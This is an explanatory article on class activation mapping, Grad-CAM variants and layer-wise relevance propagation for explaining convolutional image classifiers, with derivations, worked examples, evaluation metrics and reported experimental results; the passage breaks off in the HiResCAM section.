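# Class activation maps and layer-wise relevance propagation in dense and convolutional layers

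## Convolutional classifiers and the heatmaps that explain them

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that recognises images by sliding small pattern detectors across them. A CNN trained as a classifier takes in a photograph and returns one number for each class, such as "train" or "sheep". The number alone doesn't show which part of the photograph produced it. Class activation mapping (CAM) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) address this by producing a heatmap, a grid of values laid over the photograph, with high values where the image contributed to the number for a chosen class. CAM weights and adds up grids of activations from inside the network. LRP starts with the class's number at the output and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share.

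The practical reason for explaining a classifier's decisions is that it can score well by exploiting artefacts in its data. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) argue in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that users need to rule this out, above all in fields like medicine and self-driving cars.

### From image to class score

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. The network places a filter at one location, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and writes the result into the matching cell of a new grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The finished grid is a feature map, or channel. If a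 filter's weights match a vertical edge, its feature map has large values wherever the image has one.

Each value next goes through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,x)$, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the feature maps. Max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Later convolutional layers apply their filters to all the channels of the previous layer, so their feature maps can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as a wheel or an animal's head.

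The last convolutional layer matters most for what follows. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the activation of its channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of locations in each channel. In one network that the original CAM paper adapted from VGG, this layer has 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 locations, so $Z = 196$. Everything after this layer is the head, which turns about 200,000 activations into one score per class.

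The simplest head uses global average pooling (GAP), which replaces each feature map by its mean:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j).$$

A dense layer, also called a fully connected layer, then computes a weighted sum of all its inputs. With $w_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class under examination, the class score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k F_k,$$

plus a bias that is often small enough to ignore. Another name for the class score is the logit. Where several classes are in play, a subscript $c$ marks the class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

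$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}.$$

The probability of "train" can therefore rise only because the score for "bus" has fallen. The score $S$ does not depend on the other classes in this way, so it is the more natural quantity to explain.

### Why feature maps keep location and dense layers mix it

Each cell of a feature map depends only on a patch of the image around the corresponding location. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, neighbouring cells of a 14-by-14 map correspond to locations 16 pixels apart. The patch that influences each cell is much wider than 16 pixels, so the map is blurry. But positions in the map still match positions in the image, so we can enlarge the map to the image's size and overlay it.

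Many older classifiers have a different head. They flatten the feature maps, which means writing all the activations out in one long list, and pass the list through two or three dense layers. Neuron $m$ of the first dense layer computes

$$h_m = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \sum_{i,j} v_{mk}(i,j)\,A_k(i,j) + b_m\Big),$$

where $v_{mk}(i,j)$ is a separate weight for every channel at every location and $b_m$ is a bias. The result has an index $m$ and no longer has an $(i,j)$. A wheel at the lower left and a window at the upper right may raise $h_m$ by the same amount, and the next dense layer receives only the total.

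Anyone who knows the weights and the activations can still trace a value of $h_m$ back to the locations it came from, because the weights $v_{mk}(i,j)$ differ from location to location. Global average pooling also discards position, but its effect is very easy to undo because it treats all locations of a channel alike.

### What CAM and LRP set out to do

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM. They had networks that had learned from image labels alone, without any boxes drawn around objects, and they wanted to see whether such a network could nonetheless show where the object was. Their heatmap is a weighted sum of the feature maps of the last convolutional layer:

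$$M(i,j) = \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j).$$

Channel $k$ shows where some visual pattern occurs, and the channel weight $w_k$ measures how much that pattern counts for the class. (Zhou and colleagues define $F_k$ as a sum without the factor $1/Z$, which only rescales the weights.) The original method needs a head with global average pooling followed by a single dense layer. Most of its successors keep the weighted sum but obtain the channel weights or feature maps differently. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that generate, refine or analyse such maps.

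LRP appeared in July 2015, when Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. The method works on a classifier that somebody has already trained, and it does not require global average pooling. It assigns the whole class score to the output neuron as its relevance. That neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, those neurons do likewise, and so on to the pixels. At every layer the total has to stay the same:

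$$S = \dots = \sum_{\text{neurons in a layer}} R = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R.$$

Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. Montavon and colleagues compare the process to electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without being lost. But conservation alone does not determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. Bach and colleagues use a linear classifier to show that a method can conserve relevance and still give a senseless answer, in which every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can meet, so it has grown into a family of rules for dense and convolutional layers.

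### Faithfulness and localisation

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs in which trains nearly always stand on rails, and it comes to rely on the rails to recognise trains. A heatmap that highlights the rails is faithful because it reflects what the model used, but it has poor localisation because it overlaps little with the region a person would mark as the train. A heatmap that covers the locomotive would have excellent localisation but would be misleading about how the classifier works.

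In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises many local image features in one long vector and has no convolutional layers. For "train", the relevance fell on rail tracks. For "boat", most of it fell on the water below the boat, whereas most of a neural network's relevance fell on the boat itself. Average precision on boats was 71 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 77 per cent for the network, which gives little indication that the two relied on different parts of the image.

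CNNs have the same trouble with tracks. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, point out that labels for whole images do not contain enough information to distinguish an object from something that always accompanies it. They took CAM heatmaps for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, grouped the highlighted regions by their activations, and had a person mark which groups showed the object. In 182 classes, at least one group showed something else. Removing those groups from the heatmaps improved localisation on the affected classes by 4.9 per cent on average, and for speedboats it rose from 42 to 80 per cent. They did not retrain the network, so any contribution the background made to the class score remained, even though the improved heatmaps no longer showed it.

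A heatmap's localisation score can thus rise while the heatmap becomes less faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a map can match a person's annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful. This is a pressing problem in medical imaging. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a brain-scan benchmark in which tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a heatmap concentrated on the tumour is little evidence of what a classifier relied on.

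Checking whether a heatmap is faithful to the classifier requires changing the image and seeing how the prediction changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* with another Fisher vector classifier. Its LRP heatmaps for "horse" highlighted a source tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

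### How researchers score a heatmap

The usual measure of localisation is intersection over union (IoU). Researchers choose a threshold, treat the part of the heatmap above it as a predicted region $P$, and compare $P$ with the box or outline $B$ that a person drew:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}.$$

The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It depends on both the heatmap and the threshold used to draw a box from it. Zhou and colleagues kept the regions above 20 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected one. The pointing game is a cruder alternative that checks only whether the highest point of the heatmap lies inside the object's annotated box.

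Measures of faithfulness alter the image and watch the model's confidence, normally the softmax probability. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which proposes a successor to CAM, multiplies the enlarged heatmap onto the image, so that weakly highlighted areas go dark, and runs the classifier again. If $Y_n$ is the confidence on the full image $n$ and $O_n$ the confidence on the darkened one, then over $N$ images

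$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n} \frac{\max(0,\,Y_n - O_n)}{Y_n}, \qquad \text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbb{1}[O_n > Y_n].$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50 per cent. Average Increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rose, which can happen when the hidden background was a distraction. Low drops and frequent increases are good. Figures from different papers are not always comparable, because some authors change the masking. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), for example, keeps the top 15 per cent of pixels and discards the rest.

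*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion measures. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the heatmap highlights the pixels the model relied on, the curve drops quickly and the area under it is small. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and a large area under the curve indicates a good heatmap. The copy is blurred because the classifier might label an oval patch on a plain grey background as a balloon. All measures that alter the image have this problem, since an altered image can contain evidence that the original did not.

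A worse weakness of Average Drop and Average Increase is that a heatmap can score well on both by keeping almost the whole image. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, whose heatmap is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top left corner. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so confidence hardly changes. On ResNet-50, a standard CNN, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.38 and an Average Increase of 47.5, while the best of four genuine methods scored 8.6 and 46.0. Fake-CAM did badly on Deletion, with an area of 38 per cent against 13 to 17 for the genuine methods. It also came last on Insertion with ResNet-50, but with the VGG-16 network it beat three of the five genuine methods. A good Average Drop therefore means little unless one also knows how much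 of the image the heatmap kept.

Class sensitivity is how much a heatmap changes when the user chooses a different class to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. A method without class sensitivity would have produced much the same heatmap for "sheep" and "cow".

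The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and compares the heatmaps for the same image before and after. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be explaining anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights starting at the output and working down. Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that derives its channel weights from gradients, passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sends gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones at each ReLU, failed. The result depends somewhat on how one measures similarity. By structural similarity, one of the measures used, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation.

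*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps, whose pixels vary independently, score highly on these tests. It also shows that channels with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomized, so even a sound explanation should change only up to a point. The tests can cast doubt on a method whose heatmaps never change, but they are a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass.

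## How global average pooling makes a classifier show locations

CAM's heatmap comes from rearranging the sum that gives the class score. In the simplest head that score is $S = \sum_k w_k F_k$, and each $F_k$ is the mean of one feature map. Writing the mean out in full gives

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\sum_k w_k A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M(i,j).$$

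The network averages each channel over all locations and then combines the channels. The rearranged sum combines the channels at each location and averages afterwards. Both orders add up the same products, so the class score is exactly the mean of the map $M$, and $M(i,j)/Z$ is the amount that location $(i,j)$ contributes to it. (LRP can arrive at the same amounts by working backwards from the score.)

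*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) treats the rearranged network as a classifier of image patches. The network applies the dense layer separately at each location, with the same weights, and averages the results to get the class score.

The rearrangement works because averages and weighted sums are both linear. It would not work with a ReLU between them. Averaging 2 and −2 and then applying a ReLU gives 0, but applying the ReLU first gives 2 and 0, whose average is 1. Heads with several dense layers contain such ReLUs. Karjauv (2026) points out in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* that one can still run a nonlinear head at each location, but the results no longer average exactly to the class score.

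The derivation leaves out the dense layer's bias $b$, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Alternatively, one can add $b$ to every cell, so that the mean of $M(i,j)+b$ is the full class score. This doesn't change the ranking of locations, but it does move any threshold set as a fraction of the map's maximum. The factor $1/Z$ matters even less because it only changes the map's scale.

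### A worked example

Take a last convolutional layer with two channels of 2 by 2 locations, and a class with weights $w = (3, -1)$:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The means are $F_1 = 4/4 = 1$ and $F_2 = 8/4 = 2$, so the class score is $S = 3\cdot 1 - 1\cdot 2 = 1$. The map is

$$M = 3A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -2 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

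Its four values add up to 4, so their mean, the class score, is 1. Dividing each value by $Z = 4$ gives the contributions 3, −0.5, −0.5 and −1. A modest score can therefore result from strong evidence for the class at one location and weaker evidence against it at the other three.

A second class with weights $(-1, 1)$ also has a score of 1, but its map is

$$-A_1 + A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

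with its highest value in the opposite corner. The feature maps are the same for both classes, so CAM's class sensitivity comes entirely from the weights of the dense layer.

### What a single cell depends on

Enlarging the map to the size of the image normally means interpolating between neighbouring cells. This makes the heatmap smooth without adding any detail.

The pixels that can influence a cell make up its receptive field. One three-by-three filter has a field three pixels wide, and a second filter on top of it widens the field to five. After a pooling layer halves the grid, each further filter adds twice as many pixels. In the VGG network that Zhou and colleagues adapted, the field finally reaches a width of 228 pixels, slightly wider than the 224-pixel image. The heatmap still shows locations because, in practice, pixels near the centre of the field have far more influence than those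 at its edge. But a high value in a cell does not prove that the evidence lies at the same position in the image.

Karjauv measured how far evidence leaks in this way by giving each cell the class with the highest local score and comparing the cells with hand-drawn boxes. With an EfficientNet, a recent CNN, 55.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures had at least one background cell with the object's class. After Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to 24.6 per cent, so much of the "background" evidence had probably come from the object. For ResNet-50, it fell only from 34.5 to 28.7 per cent. Covering part of a picture creates an unnatural image, so these differences are rough estimates of the leak.

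The same study shows that a network can learn locations from image labels alone. Karjauv generated pictures with three to five geometric symbols each and labelled every picture with one of them, picked at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures had an accuracy of about 26 per cent, as expected, because it could only guess which symbol the label would name. Yet 94 per cent of the cells that covered a symbol had the class of a symbol present in the picture.

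### The experiments of 2016

Zhou and colleagues tested CAM on ILSVRC, a recognition competition that uses 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took three CNNs, AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet, and removed everything after a late convolutional layer, including the dense layers. They then added a new 1,024-channel convolutional layer, global average pooling and a single dense layer, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million labelled images. GoogLeNet already had average pooling, but its last feature maps had only 7 by 7 locations. Cutting the network off earlier raised this to 14 by 14.

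Removing the layers made classification worse. The share of validation images with a wrong top guess rose from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGG, from 31.9 to 35.0 for GoogLeNet and from 42.6 to 51.1 for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error rate to 44.9 per cent.

To measure localisation, they applied their 20 per cent threshold and drew one box for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. An image counted as correct if one of those classes was right and its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with a box drawn by a person. They also tested backpropagation, an older heatmap method that uses the gradient of the class score at each pixel.

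| Network and heatmap | Top-5 classification error (%) | Top-5 localisation error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet-GAP, CAM | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| VGGnet-GAP, CAM | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| GoogLeNet with max pooling, CAM | 13.9 | 45.3 |
| Unmodified GoogLeNet, CAM | 11.3 | 49.3 |
| Unmodified GoogLeNet, backpropagation | 11.3 | 50.6 |
| AlexNet-GAP, CAM | 26.3 | 52.2 |

The unmodified GoogLeNet classified images better than GoogLeNet-GAP but localised objects less well, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its coarse 7-by-7 maps. Most of GoogLeNet-GAP's localisation failures were due to incorrect bounding boxes. It missed the right class on 13.2 per cent of images, and on roughly another 30 per cent it named the right class but drew the box wrongly.

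On the separate test set, GoogLeNet-GAP had an error of 42.9 per cent. This fell to 37.1 per cent when its five guesses were a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the 34.2 per cent error of an AlexNet trained on boxes. But AlexNet was a weaker network, and a GoogLeNet trained on boxes had an error of 26.7 per cent, over ten points lower than the 37.1 per cent achieved without them.

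On CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, CAM located the bird in 41.0 per cent of images, against 5.5 per cent by chance. Cropping each photograph to the predicted box and classifying the crop raised accuracy from 63.0 to 67.8 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent using boxes drawn by people.

### Average pooling and max pooling

Global max pooling replaces each feature map by its largest value. Earlier work had used it to find objects, but only as single points. The difference between the two kinds of pooling is easiest to see from how the class score responds to a small change in one activation:

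$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{w_k}{Z} \;\text{ (average)}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \begin{cases} w_k & \text{at the maximum} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases} \;\text{ (max)}.$$

Training adjusts the filters according to these gradients. With average pooling, a response to any part of the object raises the score through a positively weighted channel, so filters that respond to the head, the legs and the tail all reduce the training loss. With max pooling, once a channel responds strongly to the head, a weaker response to the tail doesn't change the score. In the worked example, both channels have a maximum of 4, so max pooling gives a score of $12 - 4 = 8$. Setting the two 2s in $A_2$ to zero leaves that score unchanged, but under average pooling it lowers $F_2$ from 2 to 1 and raises the score from 1 to 2.

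Zhou and colleagues conclude that average pooling encourages a network to find the full extent of an object, though the measured advantage is modest. GoogLeNet's localisation error was 43.0 per cent with average pooling and 45.3 per cent with max pooling, but the max-pooled network also classified slightly worse. Subtracting the classification errors leaves about 29.8 and 31.4 per cent, a gap of 1.6 points. Average pooling also doesn't force a channel to respond widely. The first channel in the example has a 4 in one cell, and a channel with a 1 in every cell would have the same mean.

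Averaging can hide a small object, because a few strong cells count for little among many weak ones. Karjauv ran ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually misclassify. The network's top guess was right for only 7.2 per cent of the images, but in 38.9 per cent at least one cell's top class was correct. This suggests that some of the mistakes arise in the averaging, although the second measure is lenient because any one cell is enough.

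### Why the boxes miss part of the object

CAM's best-known failure is drawing a box around an animal's head when the task is to find the whole animal. *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Bae, Noh and Kim, 2020) traced this to three steps of the method.

The first is the pooling, which gives a channel a lower mean when it is active in fewer cells. In one of their examples, a channel for a bird's head and a channel for its body both peak at around 60, but the head covers fewer cells, so the channel means are 2.5 and 9.9. Training gives them weights of 0.04 and 0.01, so each channel adds about 0.1 to the class score. The heatmap applies these weights to the original activations, which makes the head's peak about four times as high as the body's. This correctly represents the score, because the head and body contribute equally and the head's contribution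 is concentrated in fewer cells. It is a problem only when the heatmap is used to draw a box around the bird.

Their remedy is to average over the active cells alone:

$$F_k = \frac{\sum_{A_k(i,j) > \tau_k} A_k(i,j)}{\text{number of cells with } A_k(i,j) > \tau_k},$$

where $\tau_k$ is a small fraction of the channel's maximum, or zero. With $\tau_k = 0$, the two channels of the worked example have means of 4 and 2.67 instead of 1 and 2. The network has to learn its weights with the new pooling in place.

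The second step is the weighted sum, in which negative weights lower the map inside the object. A channel that responds to cats' bodies may have a negative weight for "dog" but also respond to dogs' bodies, which look similar. Bae and colleagues made separate maps from the positively and negatively weighted channels and found that both overlapped the object's box almost equally. They therefore set negative weights to zero. In the worked example, this changes the map to 12 and three zeros. The map's mean becomes 3 while the class score stays at 1, because the map no longer includes the evidence against the class.

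To locate an object, a class activation map is usually thresholded at a fixed fraction of its maximum. When many channels peak in the same few cells, the maximum becomes so large that this threshold excludes most of the object. One fix is to replace the maximum with the 90th percentile of the map's values and keep everything above 35 per cent of that.

With VGG-16 on the bird photographs, the three changes together raised the share of correct boxes from 53.7 to 80.7 per cent when the method was given the true class. Each change alone added 10 to 12 points. On ImageNet the combined gain was only two or three points. Bae and colleagues suggest that bird species differ in small details, so the decisive regions are unusually small, and that ImageNet pictures often contain several objects. In those pictures a negatively weighted channel may be responding to another object, in which case its negative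 weight is useful.

### Whether later methods improved on CAM

Many researchers have tried to train the network to respond to more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images. ACoL and ADL erase the most strongly activated features, SPG trains the network on rough foreground masks that the network produces, and CutMix pastes patches from one training image into another. In published results up to 2019, the share of ImageNet pictures with both the class and the bounding box right rose steadily from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent, and the share of bird photographs rose from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent.

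Choe and colleagues argue that this progress was largely illusory. The task, weakly supervised object localisation, is supposed to use no boxes in training, but researchers had chosen their settings using different numbers of boxes, sometimes from the test set. The fixed threshold of 20 per cent also makes the comparison misleading, because a method that spreads the heatmap out will draw larger boxes at that threshold, even if CAM could have drawn equally good boxes by using a lower threshold.

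CAM and the five later methods each got the same small set of annotated images for choosing settings, 30 random trials, and the best possible threshold. Averaged over three networks and three image collections, CAM scored 63.8 per cent. Hide-and-Seek scored 0.2 points higher and CutMix 0.1 higher, while ADL, ACoL and SPG scored 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1 points lower. A baseline that placed a blob in the centre of every image, with no learning, scored 52.3 per cent. A model trained directly on the few annotated images scored 75.7 per cent, so even with only five or ten boxes per class, it may be better to train on them.

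The changes proposed by Bae and colleagues hold up somewhat better. They tested the changes on OpenImages, one of the three collections, with a measure from Choe and colleagues that does not depend on the threshold, and gained 1.5 to 2.9 points over CAM. The best of the five earlier methods had gained 0.4 points there on average. The gains are still much smaller than the 27 points on birds.

Heatmap methods also share a limit that none can overcome by itself. Choe and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the exact probability of "duck" for any patch of an image. Ducks usually appear on water and seldom show their feet, so a patch of water may be better evidence for "duck" than a patch with a duck's foot. In that case, any threshold low enough to include the foot also includes the water. They prove that a threshold can separate object from background only if every part of the object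 is at least as strongly associated with the class as every part of the background. More training images of water without ducks would help.

Even the stricter protocol relies on bounding boxes to select the model and the threshold. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that performance drops markedly when researchers choose both without boxes. Automatically generated boxes recovered most of the lost performance.

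### Weakly supervised localisation in 2025 and 2026

CAM is still used to draw bounding boxes. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) applies it to a VGG-16 trained on the bird photographs. It scores the boxes with a later version of Choe and colleagues' measure, which averages over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) keeps an ordinary classifier but does without the weighted sum of feature maps. Like Grad-CAM, it uses gradients of the class score. At each of several layers, it adds up the positive gradients at every location, then combines the layers into one map. This map is noisy, so Region-CAM sorts the locations into ten groups with similar features and replaces each value with its group's average. It repeats this smoothing from deep layers to shallow ones, whose groups follow object edges more closely.

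On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the average IoU between the resulting regions and the true outlines was 60.1 per cent, against 46.5 for CAM with the same network. These scores used each method's best threshold, but the lead was similar when Cai and Abhayaratne averaged over all thresholds. On ILSVRC, the method got both the class and the box right for 51.7 per cent of images, compared with 43.1 per cent without the smoothing. The grouping does not depend on the class, so the smoothing spreads evidence to any region with similar features, whether or not the classifier relied on it. The smoothing improves the outline of the object, but the values no longer add up to the class score as CAM's do.

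The highest scores now come from methods that use large models trained for other purposes. *TeD-Loc* (2025) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and *Pro2SAM* (2025) uses the Segment Anything Model. Cai and Abhayaratne object to using Segment Anything in weakly supervised work because its training data contained more than a billion outlined regions.

*TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) avoids outlines by using DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million images without labels. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains fewer than 800,000 additional parameters to divide the image into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. When given the true class, the method drew correct boxes for 77.9 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 59.0 per cent for CAM with VGG-16. Part of the gain is due to DINOv2's training, since the figure was 71.7 per cent when the method used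 a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet labels.

TriLite produces its map separately from its classification, and the map is the same for every class. The map can outline a dog more completely than CAM does, but it cannot show which part of the picture led the classifier to choose one breed over another.

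## Channel weights for networks without global average pooling

CAM takes its channel weights from the dense layer. A flattened head has a separate weight for every location of every channel, so no single weight measures how much channel $k$ matters for "train". To avoid this problem, Zhou and colleagues replaced the head and retrained the network, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

Later methods leave the network alone and calculate a number to stand in for the missing weight. Most of them have the form

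$$M(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

and differ in how they obtain $\alpha_k$. The ReLU removes locations where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. A few methods give up on one number per channel and let the weight vary with location.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients. The gradient

$$g_k(i,j) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

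is the rate at which the class score rises when one activation increases slightly. The network first processes the image as usual, which is a forward pass. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then starts from the score of the chosen class and works back to the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the result over each channel:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_k(i,j).$$

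This takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, and each additional class takes only another partial backward pass. The method works on any output that has a gradient, so Selvaraju and colleagues also applied it to image captions and to answers to questions about images.

If the head has global average pooling, Grad-CAM reduces to CAM. The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every location, so its average is also $w_k/Z$, and the weighted sum is CAM's map divided by $Z$. Software that rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 removes this constant. In the two-channel example with weights $(3,-1)$ and four locations, Grad-CAM's weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and its map before the ReLU gives each location's contribution to the score.

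Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this kind of head. For those networks, the choice between CAM and Grad-CAM makes no difference at the last convolutional layer. It matters for networks like VGG and AlexNet, and for earlier layers of any network.

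Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 with CAM on the retrained version, using ILSVRC. The top-1 localisation error, which counts only the highest-scoring class, was 56.5 per cent for Grad-CAM and 57.2 per cent for CAM. With five guesses, the errors were 46.4 and 45.1 per cent. Grad-CAM therefore performed about as well as CAM without retraining. In a related test, removing the final ReLU raised Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent, because negative values often fall on objects of other classes.

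To check faithfulness, they covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting score changes with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, so even the best method left most of the variation unexplained.

The method has nonetheless helped to find faults in classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on pictures from an image search to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on new images. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set while keeping its size the same, and the retrained network reached 90 per cent.

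Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" practically zero. Grad-CAM's heatmap for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They count this as robustness, but it also means that the heatmap for a class the network has ruled out can look as convincing as the one for its top prediction, since rescaling hides how high the score was.

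### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ was a response to pictures with several objects of the same class, for which a plain average of gradients may localise poorly. It replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_k(i,j)\big), \qquad a_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k(i,j)\sum_{p,q} A_k(p,q)}.$$

The original formula for $a_k(i,j)$ contains squares and cubes of the gradient, which replace second and third derivatives. Dividing them out gives the version above. The method requires the same amount of computation as Grad-CAM.

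Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients usually have almost no effect. In VGG-16 the second term of the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so $a_k(i,j)$ is close to one half. For one typical image, most of its values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. If all the coefficients are equal, they only rescale the heatmap, and the method reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. In rare cases the second term comes close to −2 and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude. Over 10,000 images the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000, and nothing in the theory justifies giving one location that much importance.

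The derivation also has two problems. It starts from one equation per class, which cannot determine thousands of unknown coefficients, and it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare the second problem to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $\alpha = 2x$.

To test whether the coefficients helped, they multiplied each heatmap by its image and compared the classifier's confidence on the results. They used 4,219 images that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. Compared with ordinary Grad-CAM, confidence was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ and 1.16 times as high with positive-gradient Grad-CAM. When they computed the heatmaps from gradients of the softmax output, the ratios were 1.27 and 1.25. So most of the improvement came from discarding negative gradients.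 However, this measure favours heatmaps that keep more of the image, as Fake-CAM showed for the closely related Average Drop, so higher confidence may not mean that the heatmaps are more faithful.

With global average pooling, all gradients in a channel have the same sign as $w_k$. Keeping only the positive gradients therefore removes every channel with a negative weight, as Bae and colleagues' version of CAM does, and discards the evidence against the class.

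### What averaging the gradients loses

Take a head that flattens a single channel and passes it through one dense layer without a bias:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is $0 + 4 - 2 + 4 = 6$, and the lower-left cell reduced it by 2. With a single dense layer, the gradients are simply the weights $v$. Their average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives

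$$0.5\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lower-left cell now has the same positive value as the upper-right cell, which raised the score by 4. No choice of $\alpha_k$ could fix this, because it multiplies every cell in the channel by the same number, leaving their relative sizes unchanged.

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

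$$M(i,j) = \sum_k g_k(i,j)\,A_k(i,j).$$

In the example this gives

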